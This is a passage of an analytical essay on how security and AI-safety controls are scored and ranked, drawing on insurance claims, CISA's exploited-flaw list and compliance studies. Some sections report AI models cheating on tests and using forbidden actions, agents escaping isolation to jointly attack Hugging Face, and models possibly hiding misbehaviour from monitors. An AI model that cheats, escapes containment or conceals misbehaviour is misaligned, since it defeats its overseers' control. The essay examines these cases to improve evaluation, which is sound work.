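Microsoft says it bases each value on the risk the action represents, but it gives no reason for making a preventive action worth nine times as much as a detective one. That ratio might suit a bank that can lose millions in a minute. It suits a retailer less well if fraudsters keep changing their methods, because the retailer may need its payment log to notice the change.

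The total also depends on how a company groups its assessments. Microsoft counts a technical action once, but counts a non-technical action once for each group it belongs to. A 9-point non-technical action that belongs to four groups therefore contributes 36 points, more than a 27-point technical action.

Averaging can distort the score further. For some cloud services, Microsoft scores each of a company's subscriptions separately and then takes the mean. Suppose a company has secured the only server in one subscription and none of the 999 servers in another. The action scores 50%, although the company has secured only one server in a thousand.

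Microsoft also counts its own actions toward a customer's score. It warns that its recommendations don't guarantee compliance and that customers must judge whether their own controls are effective. The warning is fair, but a manager who sees only the dashboard may never read it.

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), written by three staff at Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk and compliance, describes a shared set of 42 controls without ranking them or giving them points. Each control is linked to the risks it reduces and the legal requirements it helps to meet, and comes with a description, guidance and a configuration for the particular use. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman assume that every control reduces its linked risks by more than a negligible amount, and say that the exact degree depends on the context and on how well the company carries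 out the control.

This is more honest than assigning a precise weight that nobody can support. But a company with a small budget still has to choose between controls, and it might use the framework's interactive diagram to do so. The diagram shows each control as a circle whose size depends on its number of links. The control on documenting AI systems helps to meet the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI law and ISO/IEC 42001, so it gets a link for each. A reader could easily assume that a large circle means an important control, when its size partly reflects how many laws and standards call for the same documentation.

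### Arithmetic on labels

Many companies rate risks with a matrix, which combines a label for likelihood with a label for damage. The labels cover wide ranges. For example, "medium" likelihood might mean a 10% to 50% chance in a year, "high" likelihood more than 50%, and "medium" damage a loss of $10,000 to $100,000. Because the ranges are so wide, a matrix can put two risks in the wrong order.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Labels | Expected loss |
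|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer records | 49% | $90,000 | Medium, medium | $44,100 |
| Refund fraud | 51% | $11,000 | High, medium | $5,610 |

The matrix ranks refund fraud higher, although the leak has almost eight times the expected loss. A company that often had to choose between risks like these would do better to choose at random. Such pairs are most common when frequent problems tend to cause small losses and rare problems large ones, as is true of many kinds of accident. Narrower ranges would help, but they require better estimates, and with good enough estimates the company could calculate expected losses directly instead of using the matrix.

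Severity scores for software flaws have a similar weakness. CVSS, the standard scoring system, runs from 0 to 10. An analyst gives each flaw a set of labels, such as low or high attack complexity. In version 3.1, a formula replaces the labels with numbers and multiplies several of them together. Critics object that the labels only give an order. A high-complexity attack is harder than a low-complexity one, but the labels don't show how much harder, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

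EPSS, a newer score, is the estimated probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers fit it to records of real exploitation, and anyone with such records can check it. If 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 10%, attackers should exploit about 100 of them in the next 30 days. If they exploit 300, the scores were too low. There is no similar test of whether a CVSS score of 7 should have been a 6.

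EPSS is narrower than CVSS because it doesn't cover how much damage an attack would do. Its developers can also learn only from attacks that somebody noticed. EPSS is still a better model for scoring AI controls, because it predicts something people can count.

### Grading twelve AI developers

Scores also affect the reputations of AI developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve developers on their published policies for preventing catastrophic harm. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Within each area, they weighted the criteria by their own judgment of each one's importance.

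For each criterion, a policy could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A "partially addressed" criterion gets 25% and a "moderately addressed" one gets 50%. The method has the same weakness as CVSS, because nobody knows whether a policy that scores 50% on a criterion is twice as good as one that scores 25%.

Some of the weights are debatable too. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25% of the total, and a board committee that oversees risk counts for 2.5%. Someone who thinks the halting policy matters five times as much as the committee would produce a different score.

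Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table shows the top five, with a second score that leaves out governance and weights the other three areas equally.

| Company | Published score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

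Without governance, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and G42 falls from third to fifth. Anthropic leads only if governance has more than about 19% of the weight, assuming the other areas share the rest equally. Its one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that its policy is better than OpenAI's. G42's position also deserves some caution because, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped to write G42's policy.

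Other parts of the ranking are much more stable. Doubling the weight of each area in turn puts OpenAI and Anthropic first twice each, but G42 is always third, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the last three places. OpenAI also scores higher than nine of the other companies in all four areas, so changing the areas' weights could not put any of the nine above it, though changing the weights within areas might.

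Grades like these are more reliable for sorting policies into broad groups than for ranking them one by one. OpenAI's policy clearly meets far more of SaferAI's criteria than Cohere's does. The middle of the ranking is less certain, since xAI moves between sixth and ninth place as the weights change.

The choice of what to grade can matter more than the weights. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessments also count safety research and reports on individual models. Google DeepMind's policy has more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lowered its score.

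A high grade therefore shows that a company has promised a lot in writing. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

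### A score that can only rise

The stability of a score under different weights is good evidence only if the score could have turned out otherwise. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, propose a score for how well a company manages employees who use personal AI accounts at work. It runs from 1 to 5 and has three parts:

- the reduction in risk, with 40% of the weight
- how much of the existing AI frameworks the company can enforce, with 30%
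- the share of seven types of security tool that it has switched on, with 30%

In Bello and Hastings's model, a company climbs five levels of maturity by adding tools, and its score rises from 1.3 to 4.3. They tried other weights, and the score still rose at every level. It had to rise because its first part comes from assumptions about how much each tool helps, the second depends on the number of tools, and the third goes up whenever a company adds one.

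About two thirds of the rise comes from the second and third parts, which would go up even if none of the tools worked. Each new type of tool adds roughly 0.29 points, whether or not it reduces risk. So a company that bought a filter for outgoing data and never configured it could report progress.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge all this. They call the model directional rather than empirical, describe the rise in coverage as true "by construction", and propose a laboratory test with simulated employees to replace the assumed effects with observed ones. Until someone runs that test, the score is a reasonable way to describe a plan for adding tools, but it is not evidence that the plan will work.

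### Following one company over time

Defenders of crude scores can reply that a company doesn't need perfect weights to see whether it is improving. If a defence supplier still meets every requirement it met last year and now meets ten more, its score goes up under any positive weights, and it is very probably safer.

The argument works as long as the supplier only gains controls. If it meets four new 1-point requirements but lets a 5-point one lapse, its score falls by one point. If the lapsed requirement were worth 3 points instead, the score would rise by one. Whether the supplier appears to have improved therefore depends on the weights, as the comparison between companies A and B did.

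Tracking policies over time also requires a consistent method. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep theirs fixed so that readcan follow each developer's revisions. Such tracking is already useful, because they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. But SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, graded everything the companies had published, while the newer one covers only their safety policies. A company's grade may therefore have changed since 2024 only because SaferAI assessed different documents.

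A supplier can easily solve some of these problems by listing, next to its score, the requirements it has started or stopped meeting since the last assessment. If the list shows that the supplier now encrypts its laptops but no longer limits who can log in, a buyer can tell without any weights that they should ask about login access first.

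## Do the highest-ranked controls prevent more harm?

A buyer who asks about login access before laptop encryption is guessing that login access matters more. Insurers can check such guesses for ordinary company networks because they know which controls their customers claimed to have and which customers later had an incident. Almost no such records exist for AI agents, so network security offers the best test of how well people rank controls.

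### What insurance claims show

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matches companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divides the chance of an incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

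The last column below is calculated from the other two. It gives the share of all incidents that would disappear if every company adopted the control, assuming that the control caused the whole difference between companies with and without it. If a share p of companies lacks a control with ratio r, the value in the last column is p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1)).

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it | Incidents avoided if all had it |
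|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managing administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Aiming to fix critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

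Hardening came first by a wide margin. This surprised the analysts, because most insurers had been asking first about device security software, administrator rights and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

A company without hardening should probably add it first. But almost every company already had it, so extending administrator-rights management to the companies that lacked it would prevent more than three times as many incidents across the group as extending hardening would. A framework author therefore has to decide whether to rank controls by their value to a company that has none of them or to the typical reader.

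The ratio for hardening may also depend on very few incidents, because only 4% of the companies lacked hardening. Suppose there were 1,000 companies, with four incidents among the 40 that lacked it and 19 among the other 960. The ratio would be about 5, but one fewer incident among the 40 would reduce it to about 3.8.

Multi-factor authentication did much worse than insurers expected. Requiring it for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which means companies that did so had slightly more incidents than those that didn't. Only companies that used it for all three of remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive data did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44.

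### What 18 studies agree on

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that link security controls to real incidents, 11 of them from industry. Because the studies measured different things, the reviewers compared each control's rank within its own study. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network that an attacker can reach) ranked first most consistently. This control includes hardening and closing unused connections. Fixing known flaws quickly ranked second.

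Marsh McLennan's study is one of the 18 in the review, so the review only partly confirms its results. But patching also has good support from other studies. It was the second-strongest predictor of claims in two studies that scanned companies' networks from outside. In a third, companies running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

The review also makes the result for multi-factor authentication more puzzling, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that this control reduced the risk of a takeover by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's clients face more capable attackers.

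Both results could also be right, because a control can be nearly perfect against one kind of attack and still belong in the middle of a general ranking. If 31% of a company's incidents begin with an account takeover, a control that stops 99% of those takeovers prevents about 31% of all incidents, which gives a ratio of 1.44.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Newer claims data suggest the same. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the chance of a breach is a further 10% lower with each additional 25% of workstations and laptops that have attack-detection software. If these reductions compound, a company with the software on every machine is 27% less likely to be breached than one with it on a quarter of them, though both would tick the same box on a checklist.

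### Comparing the data with the checklists

A few controls have both a rank in NIST's draft profile for AI and claims data to compare it with, though the categories in the two sources match only roughly. The ranks below are for Secure, the part of the draft about protecting a company's own AI systems, where 1 is the highest.

| Control | Ratio in 2023 | In the top five for 2025 | NIST rank |
|---|---|---|---|
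| Secure configuration | 5.58 | Yes | 1 |
| Logging and monitoring | 2.19 | Yes | 1 |
| Fixing software flaws | 2.19 | No | 3 |
| Security awareness and phishing tests | 1.76 | Yes | 1 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | No | 3 |

The two agree fairly well, given that NIST's team called the ranking subjective. Secure configuration also stood out in CIS's coverage mapping, so three methods with different weaknesses support ranking it high.

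The main disagreement is over patching. Its bottom rank makes sense for companies that already have a working security programme, as the draft assumes, but the claims data cast doubt on this assumption. Only 53% of the companies aimed to fix critical flaws within a week, and only 24% aimed to fix high-severity flaws that quickly.

The Defense Department's points look less consistent with the claims data on one pair of controls. The Department gives security awareness training more points than limiting users' access, but in the claims data, managing administrator rights has a much higher ratio than phishing tests. Limiting access covers more than administrator rights, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives the Department a reason to revisit how many points each control gets.

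### Careful companies are safer anyway

These ratios are an unreliable guide to ranking because companies that have a control usually differ in other ways from companies that don't. A company that buys one security tool is more likely to have others, along with better staff and more cautious management. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can make a useless control look protective.

In the first table, fixing high-severity flaws quickly has a higher ratio than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. The most likely reason is that only an unusually well-run company fixes less urgent flaws within a week, and such a company is safer for many other reasons.

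Marsh McLennan ranked incident planning fifth in 2025, and companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. It's odd that planning should prevent attacks, since a plan mostly helps after an attacker has got in. Marsh McLennan explains this by saying that planning encourages better habits elsewhere, but it may equally be that companies with better habits are more likely to plan. The figure is also for companies that rehearse, so it is little evidence that a plan nobody practises helps.

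A randomised trial can separate the effect of a control from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of one healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security training were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who hadn't. Ho and colleagues concluded that this training, and the lessons shown during phishing exercises, had limited value.

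Training is in Marsh McLennan's top five, so the trial suggests that confounding explains at least some of training's high rank. Although the trial covered a single employer and measured responses to fake emails, not losses, it is better evidence about training than a comparison of companies that differ in many other ways.

### The British certificate

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. It doesn't rank them, but it is a test of whether a short compulsory list helps. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes a minister who put the figure at 92%.

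Confounding alone could produce the smaller number. Suppose 1% of careful organisations and 6% of careless ones make a claim each year, and the certificate has no effect. If every certified organisation is careful and 80% of the others are careless, the claim rate will be 1% for certified organisations and 5% for the others, a reduction of 80%. Strong selection is plausible, since The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate.

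Pye Tait Consulting also asked certified organisations how far they would have adopted the five controls without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The evaluation points out that people may overestimate their own diligence. If the answers are roughly right, certification did little to increase adoption, although the controls themselves could still explain the low number of claims.

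The scheme offers two ways to get a better answer. About 35% of the surveyed organisations first became certified mainly because government contracts required it, so they chose it less freely than the rest. If they also make far fewer claims than similar uncertified companies, careful management is a weaker explanation for the difference. Insurers could also compare the basic certificate, which relies on self-assessment, with the "Plus" version, which adds independent tests. If the two groups were similar beforehand, a large difference in claims would suggest that independent testing matters.

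### When the attack comes first

Incidents also lead companies to buy controls, which can make the controls look harmful. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US firms hit by ransomware in 2019 and 2020 with 102 firms of similar size in the same industries. The table shows the average number of security products per firm.

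| Group | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.43 | 6.51 |
| Other firms | 2.46 | 5.11 |

In 2022, the victims had more security products than the others, which on its own could be misread as evidence that the products attract attackers. In 2018, the future victims already had at least as many products as the others. But a count of products doesn't show whether anyone had configured them properly.

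A similar problem may affect *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2025), which analysed 8,377 Canadian firms. Its data on both controls and incidents come from surveys for 2021. No single protective technology predicted whether a firm had reported an incident. Large firms and firms in certain industries reported more incidents. Firms with one or two security employees were about 7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms with none, though this result is only weakly significant. The firms with security employees may have noticed more attacks.

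The Canadian result doesn't show that the technologies are useless. The estimate for anti-malware software is a fall of 3.4 percentage points in the chance of an incident, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 3. Only about a fifth of the firms had an incident, so a 10-point fall would roughly halve the risk, and the data can't rule out an effect that large.

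There is better evidence for having several basic controls than for ranking them in any particular order. Woods and Seymour cite an Israeli study of six easy controls, including up-to-date software and two-factor authentication. Among the riskiest firms, which were large and relied on e-commerce and cloud services, those with all six had a 42% chance of an incident, compared with 80% for those without them. This is probably the most useful finding for someone writing a framework with a short list of compulsory controls, but it may not hold for smaller firms and does little to show how the six should be ranked.

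A ranking that was correct when it was made may become outdated as attackers change their methods. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* describes data from the insurer At-Bay on ransomware cases where the entry point was known. Attackers entered through a virtual private network (VPN) in 38% of these cases in 2023 and 73% in 2025. Marsh McLennan's 2023 ranking uses older claims and counts incidents without weighing their cost. In At-Bay's data, the average ransomware claim cost $508,000, compared with $221,000 for claims overall, so counting incidents undervalues controls against ransomware.

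More insurance claims won't necessarily solve this. Pain and Romanosky report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026) that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by risk, because they can see little of what happens inside a company's network. If that is true after more than two decades of cyber insurance, insurers of AI agents are unlikely to price individual controls accurately soon.

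### What tests of AI systems measure

Most evidence about AI safeguards comes from tests of behaviour, and very little of it covers losses. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation, using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a big improvement on realistic work, but it doesn't help to rank safeguards because OpenAI changed several things between the two models, including the training data and the way it graded their answers. The comparison can't show which change helped. A model that was better at hiding misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

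Written instructions are among the cheapest safeguards, but models don't reliably follow them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. Testers would also need to run the tasks without the rules to learn how much the rules helped.

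A tester can measure the effect of any safeguard that can be switched off. For example, a retailer could run its refund agent on the same 1,000 requests with and without a filter for malicious messages, and compare how often it causes harm. This test doesn't work for an incident plan or a named risk owner, because they affect what people do over months. Their effects would show up mainly in incident records, which companies don't yet keep in a common format. Many of the AIUC-1 controls that a document alone can satisfy are of this kind, so their value is likely to stay a matter of judgement for some time.

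### Two incidents and their ranks

Another approach is to start from serious incidents and check how a framework ranked the controls that failed. *Putting the Blueprint for Ransomware Defense to the Test* (Brammer, 2023) did something similar, using 38 ransomware attacks from an insurer's records to test 40 safeguards from CIS's first implementation group. Brammer judged that proper use of the safeguards could have prevented 68% of the attacks. This supports the group as a whole, but the review covered only victims, so it can't show how many companies lacked the same safeguards and were never attacked.

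NIST's draft allows a small test of this kind for AI. The draft came out in December 2025, so NIST couldn't have based the ranks on anything that happened in 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. This was broadly a failure of containment. Megas and colleagues put their advice on sandboxing agents under preventing unauthorised software from running, an outcome with rank 2 in Secure.

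In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Futurism's account of the company's investigation, they prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The Jerusalem Post reported that the tool was Binance's own and that security executive Ori Segal argued the other steps needed no AI.

The theft could match an outcome ranked 1, 2 or 3, depending on which step counts as the failure. If the AI tool had too few limits on what it could do, the match would be the rank 2 outcome that also covers sandboxing. If the main weakness was that people trusted the sham interviews, the closest match is security awareness training (rank 1). If the thieves posed as authorised users, the match is authentication (rank 3). Someone who wanted to praise or attack the draft could pick the match that suited them, so a larger test should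 have people match failures to outcomes without seeing the ranks.

Two incidents would be weak evidence even if the matches were certain. In Secure, 23 of the 106 outcomes have rank 1. If the ranks were unrelated to serious failures, there would be a 61% chance that neither incident matched a rank-1 outcome. If half of all serious failures involved a rank-1 outcome, the chance would still be 25%. Finding no match would therefore favour the first possibility by only about 2.5 to 1. With 20 incidents, we would expect about four rank-1 failures under the first possibility and ten under the second, which would be much easier to tell apart.

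Failures also depend on where companies have focused their effort. If every company worked hardest on the rank 1 outcomes, most of the remaining failures would be in ranks 2 and 3, which would make a good ranking look wrong.

### Testing agents with and without a control

A better test would compare counts of specific behaviours in certified and uncertified agents. Gray Swan, a security start-up, showed in December 2026 that such counts are possible with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often models cheat across 25 scenarios.

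| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker compares models, so it doesn't measure what a cap or a certificate adds. The wide range between models could also distort a comparison of certified and uncertified agents. If certified companies tended to use GPT-6.2 Astra and uncertified ones tended to use Gemini 3.8 Flash, the certified agents would behave far better even if certification did nothing. A fair comparison needs agents built on the same model, or tests of each agent before and after certification.

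AIUC could go further by drawing lots to decide which applicants start first. The companies still waiting would serve as a comparison group that wanted the certificate just as much. Outside testers would give both groups' agents the same tasks, without knowing which agents had finished the process.

To rank individual controls, testers would need to vary them separately and together. For a refund cap and human approval, they would need four versions of the agent: one with neither control, one with only the cap, one with only approval, and one with both. Comparing the version with both to the one with only the cap shows how much approval adds once the cap is in place, which testing each control alone would miss. Five controls would require 32 versions, though testers could learn most of what they need from a well-chosen subset.

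The result also depends on which outcome the test measures. A $500 cap doesn't reduce the number of wrong refunds, so a test that only counted them would show no benefit. Testers should record the money lost and the number of customers whose records leaked. Testers should also have time to change tactics, as a real fraudster would.

These tests are practical for controls inside the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2%, a tester needs about 1,100 independent runs with the control and 1,100 without it. For controls that work only through people, such as incident plans, insurance claims may be the only direct evidence of their effect. To detect a fall in the yearly claim rate from 5% to 4%, an insurer would need about 6,700 companies with the control and 6,700 without it, and few insurers of AI agents will have that many customers soon.

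## Does ranking move effort toward paperwork?

Insurers may need years to learn which AI controls reduce losses, but researchers can already study how organisations respond to a ranking. The complaint about paperwork is right only if organisations respond by putting extra effort into documents at the expense of work that protects people. There is fairly good evidence that some ranks change behaviour, but much weaker evidence on whether they move effort into paperwork.

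### What happens when CISA lists a flaw

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It started the list in November 2021 and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw by a deadline. CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, and that the exploited ones should be the top priority. The list ranks flaws rather than controls, but it otherwise works like a top control tier with a deadline.

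Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans by the security company Bitsight to measure how quickly organisations fix flaws. The median time was 174 days for flaws listed in the catalog and 621 days for others. But nearly 60% of the listed flaws were labelled "critical" in severity, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations tend to fix critical flaws sooner anyway. The difference is smaller among flaws with the same label.

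| Severity | How much faster organisations fixed listed flaws |
|---|---|
| All flaws | 3.5 times |
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

Severity therefore explains only part of the gap. The result for medium flaws is hard to reconcile with the idea that the list itself drives the work. Listing should matter most for these flaws, because their severity label gives people no reason to hurry.

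Other explanations are possible. CISA lists a flaw only if there is evidence of real attacks and a way to fix or contain the problem. News of the attacks might have alarmed companies even without the list, and a flaw with no fix will stay open for a long time. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in 2025 organisations had patched 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, so some act on other warnings.

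A better test compares organisations that face the same flaws but different rules. Only federal agencies have to meet CISA's deadlines. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, Edwards found that agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Across all deadlines, the average difference was about 15 percentage points.

Agencies also improved more than organizations the order didn't cover, so the gap between them may not just reflect agencies being better at patching. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% at the others, which were state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. If agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as the others, the order reduced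 their share of long-exposed flaws by a further 59%.

CISA was judging its own programme, and agencies may have started with a worse backlog that was easier to reduce. Even so, the two comparisons together make it likely that a compulsory rank changes what organisations do. It seems to have done so without fines, as SecurityWeek reports that agencies had to report their patching progress to CISA but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

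The size of the effect is much less certain. Goldstein and colleagues put the average gain from listing at nine days, or 36 days for flaws that face the internet, while Edwards's medians are 447 days apart. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) warns that patching data often have a long tail of very slow fixes and depend on what counts as closing a flaw. Edwards's method includes flaws still unfixed when the study ended. An average that left those out would make slow patching look faster than it is.

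### When the top tier fills up

Ranking can redirect effort without increasing it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research in which hundreds of companies fixed an average of 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. At that rate, a company with 1,000 open flaws fixes 155 that month. If 50 of the 1,000 are on CISA's list and the company ignores the list, it will fix about eight of those 50. If it puts them first, it will fix all 50, but about 42 other flaws it would otherwise have fixed will have to wait.

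This is a good trade if attackers are much more likely to use the listed flaws, but it gets harder to make as the list grows. Abbasi, whose company Qualys sells patching software, counted 527 million cases of listed flaws on its customers' systems in 2025, up from 296 million in 2024. Organisations closed more of them than ever, yet the share still open 28 days after listing rose from 27% to 35%.

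Separate figures from Verizon, reported by CyberScoop, also got worse. Organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days.

CISA has since changed its approach. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, patching priorities depend on four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
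- whether the flaw is on the list
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack would give them

Under the directive, agencies are also supposed to defer lower-risk flaws. If ranking only shifts effort from some flaws to others, those flaws should now stay open longer at federal agencies than at organisations outside the directive. If they don't, agencies may have found extra capacity.

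None of this shows effort moving toward paperwork. Patching is a technical control, and a scanner can check from outside whether an organisation has done it. CISA's list is therefore evidence that ranking can direct effort toward protection, at least when somebody can see the result.

### Security problems that survive full compliance

The evidence on paperwork comes mostly from studies of compliance in general. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, read three US security standards line by line, looking for security problems that would remain or arise if an organisation followed every instruction exactly. They found 148 problems and showed 49 of them, chosen to favour the most serious, to four experts who worked with the standards.

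| Standard | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | **148** | **49** | **36** | **10** | **3** |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem in practice. The electric grid expert confirmed far fewer problems than the others, perhaps because he had helped write many of the grid standards, or because, as he argued, other standards in the same series fill some of the gaps.

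Some of the tax standard's problems are serious. It lets technicians restore a system without checking whether an attacker has tampered with the backup. It also requires users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Obeying this rule may make an organisation less secure.

But just over half of the 148 problems were processes that the standards described in too little detail. Solving these partly requires better documents, such as a plan that names who must fix a flaw and by when. The study is strong evidence that a perfect score doesn't mean good security, but it doesn't show that compliance makes organisations less secure overall, because Stevens and colleagues didn't compare compliant organisations with similar ones that had no standard to follow.

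Interviews give some idea of how much time audits take. New York City's cyber defence agency spent about four months preparing for a tax-data inspection, which occupied its compliance team and several technicians. A payment-card assessor said that companies typically put one or two full-time employees on preparation for 30 to 40 days. Part of the aim was to finish fixing known flaws before the inspectors arrived, so not all of that time went to paperwork. Fixing the flaws sooner would have been better, but some might have stayed open without the inspection.

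The payment-card standard had extra audit checks for companies that chose to use certain optional controls, such as automated monitoring of wireless networks. A company that adopted one of these controls could fail its check, and could avoid this by leaving the control out. Ranking a control as optional could therefore discourage companies from using it. Stevens and colleagues inferred this from the standard's text, rated the risk as low, and didn't report any company dropping a control for this reason.

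The grid expert described a similar incentive. Power companies that look for weaknesses beyond what the rules require may discover a violation, and the regulator can fine them even if they report it themselves. This account fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that rewarding measured work can reduce the effort people put into unmeasured work, but it is one expert's view.

A later survey suggests that compliance doesn't use up all the effort available for security. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals for *Above and Beyond*, and 37 said their organisations had gone beyond what they thought the rules required. Common additions were multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual devices. Only ten of the 40 thought compliance was enough for basic security.

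These answers count against the idea that organisations stop once they have passed the audit. They are weaker evidence about how organisations divide their effort between paperwork and protection, because the survey didn't measure the hours spent on each. The researchers also recruited partly through personal contacts, and people who volunteer for a security survey may work at unusually careful organisations.

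### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for a compulsory AI rule that employers can largely satisfy with documents. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the conditions for using such a tool: it must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates or employees must receive certain notices.

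The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the result it publishes is poor. The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and how to interpret much of the evidence.

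Employers published very few audits under this law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the first six months, whereas critics of paperwork might have expected a large number that changed nothing. The count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, which it allows them to decide for themselves.

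A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency did little proactive enforcement and didn't review bias audits adequately. The agency agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations.

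According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that publishes nothing looks the same from outside as one that has no AI to audit, so staying silent can be safer and cheaper than posting a bad audit.

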